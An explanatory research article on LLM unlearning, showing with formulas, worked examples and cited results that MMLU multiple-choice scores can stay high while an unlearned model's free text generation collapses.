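# Why multiple-choice scores miss damaged text generation in unlearned language models

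## What is unlearning, and how is its cost to the rest of the model usually measured?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and not in separate records that an engineer could delete. Unlearning changes a trained model's weights to try to remove some chosen knowledge or behaviour while keeping the rest. Developers want to remove private data, copyrighted text and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The alternative is to train a new model from scratch without the unwanted data, which is too expensive to repeat on request.

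Two collections of text define the job. The forget set holds the data whose influence should go, and the retain set holds data on which the model should stay as it was. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to remove hazardous biology, so they used research papers from PubMed as the forget set and Wikitext, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. Most methods then train the model further on both sets at once. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a comparison of twelve methods, write the common objective as

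$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D_f$ and $D_r$ for the forget and retain sets, $\ell_f$ for a loss that falls as the model forgets, and $\ell_r$ for a loss that rises as the model drifts on the retain set. The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the exchange rate between them. The retain set is only a sample of what the model can do, and nothing in the objective directly protects an ability that the sample leaves out. Researchers therefore need a retain evaluation, meaning a separate test of what the unlearned model should still be able to do. Papers in the field usually call the result "utility".

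### Three families of methods

Fan and colleagues sort the methods by what the forget loss does. Divergence-driven methods push the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the original model. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards and makes the forget text less likely at each step. Left alone it tends to wreck the model. GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set as a counterweight. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) puts a brake on the ascent itself, with the loss

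$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$. This factor is 1 at the start, when the two models agree, and shrinks towards zero as the forget text becomes unlikely, which slows further updates. SimNPO, a later variant, drops the original model from the formula and divides the log-probability by the length of the response.

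Representation misalignment leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the network's internal activations. Its standard example is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with their benchmark. Its forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

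where $M_\theta(t)$ is the activation vector at one chosen layer for token $t$, $L$ is the number of tokens in the text, $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction fixed at the outset and $c$ sets how far to push along it. On hazardous text the activations grow large and point somewhere meaningless, which later layers struggle to process. The retain loss is the squared distance between the new and the original activations on Wikitext. RMU updates the weights of only three layers.

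Rejection-based methods give the model something to say in place of the forgotten answer. The plainest version trains it to reply "I don't know", or a variant of that, to questions from the forget set:

$$\ell_{\text{IDK}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f,\; y\in D_{\text{IDK}}}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

with $D_{\text{IDK}}$ a stock of such replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a general technique for training on pairs of better and worse answers, can serve the same purpose if the refusal counts as the better answer and the original response as the worse one. These methods need questions to refuse. When Fan and colleagues applied them to a forget set of plain scientific text, they first had GPT-4o rewrite it as question-and-answer pairs.

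### Three ways to score one question

The retain evaluation is usually MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, taking the questions from practice exams and similar sources. They chose multiple choice because generated language is hard to evaluate and has no standard metric. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difficulty to paraphrase, since a correct answer can be worded in many ways and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings match are the very models under test. With a fixed list of options, evaluators don't have to judge whether different wordings match.

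But it does not specify how to get an answer from the model. For example, the question "Why does ice float on water?" might come with the four options below. The prompt $x$ contains the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:". The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Log-likelihood of the option text | Length in bytes | Log-likelihood per byte |
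|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. It is cold | 0.10 | −6.0 | 10 | −0.60 |
| B. It is less dense than liquid water | 0.30 | −8.5 | 34 | −0.25 |
| C. It contains salt | 0.05 | −11.2 | 16 | −0.70 |
| D. It repels water | 0.05 | −9.9 | 15 | −0.66 |

**Ranking the letters.** The evaluator looks at the model's prediction for the single token after "Answer:" and takes whichever of the four letters has the highest probability:

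$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{k\in\{A,B,C,D\}} \log P(k\,|\,x)$$

The model's answer is B, which is correct. Papers often refer to the top logit, the highest raw score the network produces before it converts scores to probabilities. The conversion preserves order, so the top logit and the top probability select the same answer. The original MMLU evaluation used this procedure, which takes little compute because one pass through the network yields the scores for all four options.

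**Ranking the option texts.** Here the evaluator feeds each option's full text $a_k$ to the model and adds up the log-probabilities of its $m_k$ tokens:

$$S_k = \sum_{j=1}^{m_k}\log P(a_{k,j}\,|\,x, a_{k,<j}), \qquad \hat{k} = \arg\max_k S_k \quad\text{or}\quad \arg\max_k \frac{S_k}{\text{bytes}(a_k)}$$

The plain sum picks A, which is wrong. Each extra token multiplies the option's probability by a number below one, so short options have an advantage. Dividing the sum by the option's length in bytes picks B. Many unlearning papers use lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program that Biderman and colleagues maintain, which can report both versions. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* gives their names as "acc" and "acc_norm". Dividing by the number of tokens is also possible, but the result depends on how the model splits text into tokens.

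**Generating an answer.** The model writes, and a search pattern looks for a letter in what it wrote. With greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token,

$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{v\in V} P(v\,|\,x,\hat{y}_{<t}), \qquad \hat{k} = \text{extract}(\hat{y})$$

where $V$ is the model's entire vocabulary. In the example the four letters share only half of the probability. Suppose the word "Because" has 0.35. The model then begins "Because", perhaps goes on to a perfectly good explanation, and scores zero if the pattern finds no letter.

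Ranking letters and ranking texts both give what can be called an option-likelihood score, which is the model's accuracy when the listed option with the highest probability counts as its answer. The choice of procedure can change the score substantially. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that all claimed to run MMLU. LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% when the program ranked letters and 63.7% when the model had to generate the letter, but 48.8% under an early version of lm-evaluation-harness that ranked complete answers, including both letter and text. The developers later changed the harness to match the original letter ranking. Some weaker models scored higher with complete answers. GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, scored 26.2% by letters and 33.3% by complete answers.

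Across the eight models in that comparison, scores from ranking letters and from generating a letter differed by at most 2.4 points. The prompts contained five worked examples, which show a model the expected format, and the models' ability to write had not been damaged. Letter ranking is a reasonable substitute for generating a letter under those conditions, but after unlearning, its score can stay the same while the model's writing breaks down. Even the generation method tests very little writing, since in Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), which uses it, the model only has to produce "A", "B", "C" or "D".

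### The WMDP protocol and its successors

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to test knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge without including it. Li and colleagues applied unlearning for biology and cybersecurity to three open models, aiming for near-random accuracy on the matching questions. They gave the models no worked examples, took the highest logit among A, B, C and D as the answer, and used version 0.4.2 of lm-evaluation-harness to standardize the prompts. They used the same setup on MMLU to measure general knowledge. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, RMU cut biosecurity accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2%, but MMLU accuracy only from 58.1% to 57.1%. They also ran MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by a judge model, which later work has not always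 included.

Fan and colleagues catalogue twelve unlearning methods, seven of which earlier studies had tested on WMDP. By their count, researchers had checked utility with multiple-choice questions for all seven, and had also used free-form answers on that benchmark for only three.

Papers from 2026 still rely on MMLU to measure utility. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *EvoMU*, report MMLU accuracy as the only utility measure in their WMDP experiment, as do Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) likewise scores WMDP and MMLU by question-answering accuracy. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), which uses a benchmark of invented authors, also checks general capability with zero-shot MMLU in lm-evaluation-harness. Nearly all of its baseline models stay within 2 points of the original, so the paper concludes that unlearning leaves MMLU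 "essentially intact". That conclusion is accurate for MMLU, but it doesn't show that the model as a whole is intact.

EvoMU shows why the choice of test can affect more than the reported results. It searches automatically for new unlearning loss functions and ranks the candidates half by forgetting and half by utility. Damage that the utility measure misses does not lower a candidate's rank.

Some recent work is more careful. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) takes the highest-scoring of the four options as the model's answer, as WMDP did, but treats a steady score as evidence about only one aspect of utility. It also measures repetition and uses a judge model to compare the unlearned model with the original. *RA$^2$* (2026) supplements its multiple-choice results by having the models write out the option text for 500 questions from each of two test sets.

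### Chance level and sampling error

A model that guesses at random among four options scores 25% on average, so the useful part of the MMLU scale starts at 25%. Zephyr's 58.1% is 33.1 points above chance. RMU's loss of one point is about 3% of that margin. LLMU, an older method in the same comparison, lowered the score to 44.7%, a loss of 13.4 points, or about 40% of the margin.

Unlearning aims to lower WMDP accuracy to about 25%, the score expected from random guessing, but a crude method can lower MMLU to the same level. When Wang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Zephyr, average WMDP accuracy fell to 24.5% and MMLU fell from 60.8% to 24.3%. In Batorski and Swoboda's experiment, GradDiff reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU score from 65% to 26%. MMLU detects this kind of collapse, but near 25% it can't distinguish a badly damaged model from a completely broken one.

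Small changes raise a different question, which is whether they are real. If the test questions are a sample from some larger pool of similar questions, an accuracy $p$ on $n$ of them has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The commonly used MMLU test set has 14,042 questions. At 58% accuracy, the standard error is 0.42 points and the 95% interval is about ±0.8 points, in line with the intervals of 0.7 to 0.8 that Biderman and colleagues report for several models. On a subsample of 5,000 questions, the standard error rises to 0.70 points. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) draws 40 random questions from each of its question sets to save computation, and a score on one such sample has a standard error of nearly 8 points.

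Comparing a model before and after unlearning is somewhat easier, because both versions answer the same questions. If the two scores on the full test were treated as independent, their difference would have a standard error of 0.59 points, and RMU's one-point loss on Zephyr could plausibly be noise. But if unlearning changed one answer in ten from right to wrong or wrong to right, the standard error of the difference would be about $\sqrt{0.10/14042}$, or 0.27 points, and the same loss would almost certainly be real. Finding out how many answers changed in this way requires both versions' results on each question, not just their overall accuracies.

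None of these figures includes the effect of the prompt, which can be far larger. Biderman and colleagues measured Mistral-7B at 48.3% on MMLU with one common prompt style and at 58.6% with another. Scores from before and after unlearning are therefore comparable only if both use the same prompt and scoring rule.

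## Why can a model that no longer writes properly still pick the right option?

On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator reads four numbers from a single prediction, one for each answer letter, and picks the largest. The model therefore only has to rank the right letter above three others. To write an answer, it has to give the right token a higher probability than every other token in its vocabulary, and it has to do this hundreds of times in a row, partly based on text it wrote itself. Unlearning can damage its ability to do this and still leave it able to rank the four letters.

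Part of the explanation is arithmetic and holds for any model. The rest depends on how damaged models behave, and the evidence for that part is weaker because most of the relevant experiments used undamaged models.

### The score depends only on the order of the options

Take a question whose correct answer is B. The table gives invented probabilities for the token after "Answer:", before and after unlearning.

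| Next token | Original model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.0020 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| All four letters | 0.90 | 0.004 |
| Everything else | 0.10 | 0.996, mostly one junk token |

Letter ranking picks B, the correct answer, for both models. Greedy decoding prints "B" for the original model and junk for the unlearned one. If the unlearned model sampled its next token from these probabilities, it would produce one of the four letters about once in 250 tries.

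The total for the four letters is the option mass, $M(x)$. It fell from 0.90 to 0.004 and the score did not move. Each letter's probability equals the option mass times that letter's share of it, $q_k(x)$:

$$P(k|x) = M(x)\,q_k(x), \qquad \arg\max_k P(k|x) = \arg\max_k q_k(x)$$

The option mass $M(x)$ is the same for all four letters, so it cancels when the evaluator compares them. It can therefore become arbitrarily small without changing the accuracy score.

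The shares can shift too, up to a point. In the example B's share of the option mass fell from 78% to 50%. If $d_k$ is the drop in option $k$'s log-probability, the answer stays B as long as

$$d_B - d_k < \log\frac{P_{\text{orig}}(B|x)}{P_{\text{orig}}(k|x)} \qquad \text{for } k = A, C, D$$

In the original model, B's log-probability is higher than C's by $\log 7$, or 1.95 nats. A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, and a drop of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7. B dropped by 5.86 nats and C by 4.61, so B lost 1.25 nats of its lead and still ranks above C. If all four letters had dropped by 20 nats, which divides each probability by nearly 500 million, the answer would still be B. The answer can change only if the letters drop by different amounts, and on questions that the original model answered by a wide margin, it can stay the same even when those amounts differ considerably.

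Ranking the full option texts hides damage nearly as much as ranking the option letters. If every token of every option becomes less likely by the same factor, the average log-probability per token drops equally for all four options and their order stays the same. If the log-probabilities are summed instead, longer options lose more, so uniform damage pushes the choice towards shorter ones. Letter ranking and full-text ranking can also give different results for the same unlearned model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports a case in which fine-tuning, meant to bring forgotten knowledge back, restored the base model's accuracy under letter ranking but not under ranking by the average log-probability of the answer text.

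Experiments on undamaged models suggest that answering with a letter and favouring the right letter are partly separate abilities, so a model could lose the first and keep the second. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, measured option mass, the total probability a model gives to the answer options, in six models on 1,140 MMLU questions. Showing a model the list of options without the question raised option mass from 0% to 67% on average, but changed accuracy by only about 6 points. Adding the question raised option mass by a further 3 points and accuracy by 12. This suggests that the form of the answer depends mostly on seeing the list, while the model relies mostly on the question to rank the options.

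Option mass and accuracy also don't always rise together. Across the prompts that Wiegreffe and colleagues tried, the correlation between option mass and MMLU accuracy was 0.98 for one GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, and −0.84 for another, curie. These results show that option mass can change without a matching change in how a model ranks the options, but not that unlearning causes this.

Probabilities add up to one, so other tokens gain whatever the letters lose. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this competition in ordinary models, where an answer such as "computer" loses probability to "PC", which means the same thing. After unlearning, the tokens that gain probability may be meaningless. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) points out that gradient ascent, GradDiff and RMU drive the model away from its original output on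 the forget set without defining a new one, and that the model then tends to produce random tokens. NPO's loss doesn't specify a replacement output either. The gradient-ascent loss also has no lower bound, so training never reaches a point at which the model has forgotten enough, and longer runs do more general damage.

### One token against three hundred

Even a model that reliably produces the right letter may be unable to write the paragraph that should follow. Suppose unlearning leaves a 1% chance, at each token, of an error from which the text cannot recover. The chance that a 300-token answer comes out sound is then

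$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. The multiple-choice test needs one token, so the same fault costs at most about one point, which is what RMU lost on Zephyr.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task a model can complete from its accuracy at each step. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the longest task the model can complete with probability $s$ is about $\ln s/\ln p$ steps. With $p = 0.99$, it has an even chance of writing 69 tokens without an error, and with $p = 0.999$, about 690. Raising single-token accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore takes a model from breaking down within a short paragraph to being able to fill a page.

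Sinha and colleagues state that this assumes errors occur at a constant rate and independently at each step, and that the model never corrects itself, but neither assumption holds for real text.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the first assumption. In the studies they review, only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and the others become easier to predict as the text goes on. They propose separate error rates for $k$ key tokens and the remaining $n-k$:

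$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If 27 of 300 tokens are key tokens, and the model has a 1% error rate at each of them and makes no errors elsewhere, the answer stays correct 76% of the time. But this also assumes far fewer errors in total. If the model still makes three errors per 300 tokens on average, all of them at key tokens, the error rate there is 11% and the answer stays correct about 4% of the time. Concentrating the errors at key tokens doesn't help by itself, so the model has to make fewer errors or recover from them.

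Arbuzov and colleagues present their formula as a synthesis and have not fitted it to a benchmark. Their evidence also comes from undamaged models, for which grammar and common phrases make most tokens easy to predict. An unlearned model that produces garbled text gets those easy tokens wrong too.

Whether text can recover from an error is an older question. A language model trains on human text, but when it writes it continues its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The worry is that one bad token makes the context unfamiliar, which makes the next bad token more likely. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, put bounds on the effect. If the average error per token on human text is $\epsilon$, the total excess error $R$ over $T$ tokens of the model's own writing satisfies

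$$T\epsilon \le R \le T^2\epsilon$$

The lower bound on total error assumes that errors don't accumulate, and the upper bound is the worst case. A small GPT-2 model continued 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens, and its predictions were compared with those of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The total error grew almost as fast as the square of the length. Accumulation made it 61% larger under greedy decoding and 25% to 49% larger under several kinds of random sampling.

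*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found a much smaller effect. In its experiments, a model trained on Wikipedia text continued either real passages or passages it had written itself. Starting from real text improved the quality and diversity scores by less than 1%, and the gain did not clearly grow as the passages lengthened from 20 to 60 words. The model even returned to fairly good prose after a passage of shuffled words. Decoding may explain part of the disagreement, since this study sampled at random, while errors in the GPT-2 experiment accumulated most under methods that search for the most likely text. Still, the assumption that a model cannot recover from its errors looks too pessimistic, at least for ordinary errors in an undamaged model.

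It fits repetition loops much better. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) fed a model the same sentence up to 100 times and tracked the probability of its tokens. One repetition raised the probability of more than 90% of them. Further repetitions raised it until it levelled off, even when the sentence was a string of random tokens. Only about 0.02% of sentences in their Wikipedia corpus repeat the one before.

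More recent work reports similar findings. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes loops as self-reinforcing and hard to escape. According to *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), models can repeat themselves when they are uncertain about the next token, and smaller models do so more often than large ones. An unlearned model may be similarly uncertain and start repeating after a single junk token, but this is an inference because these studies did not test unlearned models.

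Errors can also lead to more errors without any loop. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, adding one number per turn from a list in the prompt. The more wrong totals they planted in the earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This also happened with larger models, but not with models that reason at length before answering, so the argument that errors compound applies less to those models.

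### Clean text in the test and in the training

An MMLU prompt is written entirely by humans, and the model predicts only one token after it, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. The same is true when the full option texts are ranked, because the evaluator supplies each token of the option regardless of what the model would have written.

Training usually works in the same way, under the name of teacher forcing: the model predicts each token of a given text from the true tokens before it. Retain losses follow this pattern. Singh and colleagues write theirs as

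$$\mathcal{L}_r = \frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\text{JSD}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $N_r$ is the number of retain examples and JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the new model's prediction is from the original's. The term that matters here is $y_{<t}$, the earlier tokens, which come from the retain set. The simpler loss that trains the model to predict the retain text has the same term, and RMU compares activations on the same kind of given text.

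| Procedure | Text before the predicted token |
|---|---|
| Retain loss on Wikitext | human text |
| Letter ranking on MMLU | human text |
| Free generation | a human prompt, then the model's own output |

The retain loss preserves the model's predictions on human text, and the multiple-choice test also measures predictions on human text, though Wikitext looks little like an exam. If a fault appears only when the model continues its own output, the retain loss does nothing to prevent it, and the test can't detect it either.

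Good predictions on human text are also a weak guarantee of good writing. For a 300-token answer, the upper bound on the total error is 300 times the lower bound, so a small average error on human text is compatible with anything from slight to severe damage. Arora and colleagues checked this using perplexity, the standard teacher-forced measure of how well a model predicts a text. The logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error per token on human text, but only 0.40 with the error per token during generation. Their model was an undamaged GPT-2, so the figures show that the measure is weak, but not how much unlearning adds to that weakness.

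A retain loss that compares the model with its original also has no effect on the first update, because it starts at its minimum, where its gradient is zero. The forget loss alone determines that update. Singh and colleagues calculated the size of the forget loss's gradient with respect to the logits when the model is trained towards a fixed refusal. If the refusal token has probability $q$, the usual Kullback-Leibler loss has a gradient of size $2(1-q)$. When $q$ is near zero, this is close to its maximum of 2, while the gradient of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is close to zero. In their experiment with the Kullback-Leibler loss, the unlearned model's win rate (how often a judge model prefers its answers to the original's) dropped early and did not recover, even though the retain loss was used throughout training.

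### The options supply the answer

A multiple-choice question also includes the correct answer, so the model only has to recognise it, which is easier than recalling it. In the question about ice, the model has to favour B over three alternatives, but it doesn't have to come up with "It is less dense than liquid water", spell it, or fit it into a sentence.

Multiple-choice scoring also compares far fewer candidates. The correct letter only needs a higher probability than three others, whereas each token of a written answer is chosen from the whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens in Llama-3. Weak knowledge can therefore raise a multiple-choice score even when it isn't enough to produce a correct written answer. A model that can rule out two wrong options and guesses between the other two scores 50% on average, though it might never produce either of those answers unaided.

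How much it helps to see the answer options depends on the model. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 and FLAN-T5, which were trained to follow instructions, needed to see the options to reach good accuracy, while curie and OPT 30B, which were not, did best without them. Many unlearning experiments use instruction-trained models such as Zephyr and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so seeing the options probably helps those models too.

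A model that can no longer write properly will fail to write out an answer whether or not it still retains that answer. *RA²* had unlearned models write out the text of the right option. Those unlearned with gradient ascent and GradDiff gave degenerate output throughout, meaning text that was empty, extremely short or highly repetitive.

### Option probabilities measured after unlearning

The worked example assumed that unlearning can push all four letters down together. Fan and colleagues looked for this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by comparing the logits of the four letters with those of each model's top four tokens. NPO pushed all the letters to similarly low logits, far below those of its top tokens, which were junk. On one question that the original model answered correctly with B, the NPO model ranked D highest of the four letters, and its written answer repeated "@nate". The RMU model also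 ranked D highest, but its logits stayed closer to the original model's, and mainly the order of the letters changed. Its written answer used ordinary words but made no sense: "it is not the way it is added by someone".

Fan and colleagues compared logits on WMDP questions, which cover the subject that the models had to forget. NPO can push the option letters below junk tokens on these questions, so the options can realistically have very little total probability. But unlearning is meant to destroy the order of the options on such questions, and NPO left the letters with nearly equal logits. On a retain question, the letters would have to become improbable and still keep their order, which the comparison does not test.

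After unlearning with NPO, Qwen2.5-14B still scored 72% on MMLU but solved none of the maths problems in GSM8K, which require written working. These scores don't show whether junk tokens already outrank the answer letters at the first token, or whether the first token is fine and the text becomes incoherent later. Measuring option mass on the MMLU questions would help distinguish these two cases.

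*Leak@k* (2025) offers indirect evidence of a joint drop. It added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to WMDP's biology questions, which are also forget-set questions, and ranked the options by their text. The original model chose the fifth option 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. In the unlearned models, all four real options ranked below the new one more often, a change that a four-option test cannot detect.

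The drop extends beyond the forget set. *Compared to What?* (2026) measured the log-probability of correct answers to questions about individual people, using GPT-2 and Qwen3. For people in a control group, whom no model had learned about, NPO lowered this log-probability by 10 to 17 nats, dividing the probability by about 22,000 to 24 million. For people in the forget set, it fell by a further 8 to 32 nats. The control questions listed no options and the models had never learned the answers, so these results show that suppression is widespread, but not whether a model would still rank the correct option first.

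*Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (Seo and Kim, 2026) measured option mass directly in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked positions over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Seo and Kim trained the model to suppress its activations along 64 directions in each of three layers. These directions were associated with text about hacking in one version and random in a control version.

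| | Original | Hacking-related directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy, letter ranking | 64.6% | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| *On 100 WMDP cybersecurity questions:* | | | |
| Median option mass | 97.97% | 0.22% | 0.43% |
| Accuracy, letter ranking | 40% | 27% | 28% |
| Accuracy, generated answers | 26% | 3% | 7% |
| Empty answers | 0% | 91% | 90% |

Option mass fell even more steeply than in the worked example, while MMLU accuracy dropped by only 2 to 4 points. But option mass was measured on forget-set questions, where letter ranking had fallen almost to chance. The first unlearned model got 27 questions right by ranking, most of them probably by luck, and left 24 of those blank when it had to generate an answer.

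Seo and Kim suspect that their own retain loss caused the collapse. It compares the original and new models' probabilities for the four letters on MMLU questions, after rescaling each set to add up to one. The loss therefore depends on the shares $q_k$ and not on the option mass. Adding the same constant to all four logits leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't penalize an equal drop in all four. To test whether this caused the collapse, they suggest measuring option mass on MMLU and adding a loss that preserves it.

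One of their smaller experiments, which used weaker suppression and three training runs per method, included generated answers to retain questions. One control suppressed arbitrary directions, and another suppressed directions drawn at random from a learned dictionary of features. Although their MMLU scores by letter ranking were almost the same, 63.5% and 63.6%, the first control left 3% of answers empty and the second 31% when the models had to generate answers to 25 MMLU questions. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few questions.

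## How large is the gap, and which unlearning methods show it?

The paper that set the WMDP protocol already showed the gap. Li and colleagues tested unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a conversation test in which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. In the paper's first version, from 2024, unlearning with a method called LLMU lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible grade. Its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 45.2%, which on its own would suggest a weakened model that still works.

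### The WMDP baselines

The first version presented CUT, a method that pushed the activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Further experiments showed that the effect came from making the activations larger, not from the direction, so later versions replace CUT with RMU, which uses a random direction. The scores below come from version 7. The "margin lost" columns show each drop as a share of the distance from the original model's score to the floor, which is 25% on MMLU and 1 on MT-Bench.

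| Zephyr-7B | MMLU | Margin lost | MT-Bench | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1% | | 7.33 | |
| RMU | 57.1% | 3% | 7.10 | 4% |
| SCRUB | 51.2% | 21% | 1.43 | 93% |
| LLMU | 44.7% | 40% | 1.00 | 100% |
| SSD | 40.7% | 53% | 5.48 | 29% |

SCRUB trains a copy of the model so that its outputs differ from the original's on the forget set and match them on the retain set. SSD finds the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set and shrinks them. The methods rank differently on the two tests. SSD lowered the MMLU score more than any other method did, but only RMU scored higher on MT-Bench. SCRUB kept four fifths of its MMLU margin but almost none of its MT-Bench margin.

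SCRUB's row needs some caution because its scores changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, it scored 53.7% on MMLU and 7.09 on MT-Bench, close to the original model. The paper's revision note covers the switch to RMU but doesn't mention SCRUB. A new training run with different settings could account for the change. If so, two SCRUB models only 2.5 points apart on MMLU differ by more than 5 points on MT-Bench. If the later MT-Bench score is a mistake, SCRUB shows no hidden damage. LLMU's result doesn't have this problem, since its MT-Bench score, like SSD's, is the same in both versions.

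RMU did little harm on either measure, including in larger models. Yi-34B went from 72.6% to 70.6% on MMLU and from 7.65 to 7.59 on MT-Bench. Mixtral-8x7B went from 68.2% to 67.1% on MMLU and from 8.30 to 8.17 on MT-Bench. So a high MMLU score after unlearning sometimes accompanies good text generation, but readers can't tell when from the score alone.

Li and colleagues adapted the other methods themselves. SCRUB and SSD come from image classification, and LLMU used training samples cut to 200 characters. The table is therefore good evidence that MMLU can miss severe damage, but weaker evidence of how well each method could perform if its inventors applied it.

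### One hundred historical facts

Singh and colleagues tested seven unlearning methods, including their own, JensUn, on both multiple choice and writing. Their forget set has 100 questions about five historical events, including the Challenger disaster, the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. The retain set has 400 questions about neighbouring topics, such as Apollo 11 and the eruption at Pompeii. Every answer is a single word or a short phrase. JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea" to the forget questions and to keep the original model's predictions on the retain set.

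They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for ten epochs, or passes through the data, with five paraphrases of each question. To check what remained, they used three measures:

- MMLU accuracy on a subset of 5,000 questions.
- A repetitiveness score on answers to 1,000 everyday instructions from a collection called AlpacaEval. Despite its name, a *low* score means that the text keeps repeating the same word sequences.
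- Win rate on 300 AlpacaEval prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Ties count as half a win, so 0.5 means no change.

The first column of figures below is the share of forget questions that the model still answered correctly in at least one wording.

| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Forget-set accuracy | MMLU | Repetitiveness score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 59.6% | 637 | 0.50 |
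| JensUn | 0% | 59.9% | 592 | 0.47 |
| RMU | 19% | 56.6% | 628 | 0.47 |
| DPO | 32% | 58.5% | 628 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 6% | 57.6% | 447 | 0.27 |
| GradDiff | 2% | 57.5% | 442 | 0.22 |
| SimNPO | 32% | 57.7% | 101 | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 23.4% | 0 | 0.00 |

SimNPO lost 1.9 points on MMLU, while its win rate fell to 0.10. Both kinds of test show the damage from gradient ascent. Among the other six unlearned models, MMLU scores span 3.3 points and win rates run from 0.10 to 0.47. RMU has the lowest MMLU score of the six but ties for the highest win rate. NPO, GradDiff and SimNPO are within 0.2 points of one another on MMLU, too close to tell apart, yet the judge rated SimNPO's answers much worse than NPO's. With 300 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is at most 0.03, so sampling error could explain the difference between 0.47 and 0.50 but not a win rate of 0.10.

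Singh and colleagues advise against relying on MMLU because ranking the answer options favours models that no longer produce sensible text. They accept that MMLU partly measures general knowledge, but say it doesn't measure how useful a model is in conversation. They cite gradient ascent and GradDiff as examples, but in this experiment only GradDiff shows the problem, because gradient ascent's MMLU score had also fallen to chance.

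GradDiff's answers often repeated a single token, while NPO and SimNPO gave short, inadequate ones. Very short answers also lower the repetitiveness score because they contain few different word sequences, so SimNPO's score of 101 doesn't necessarily mean that its answers were repetitive.

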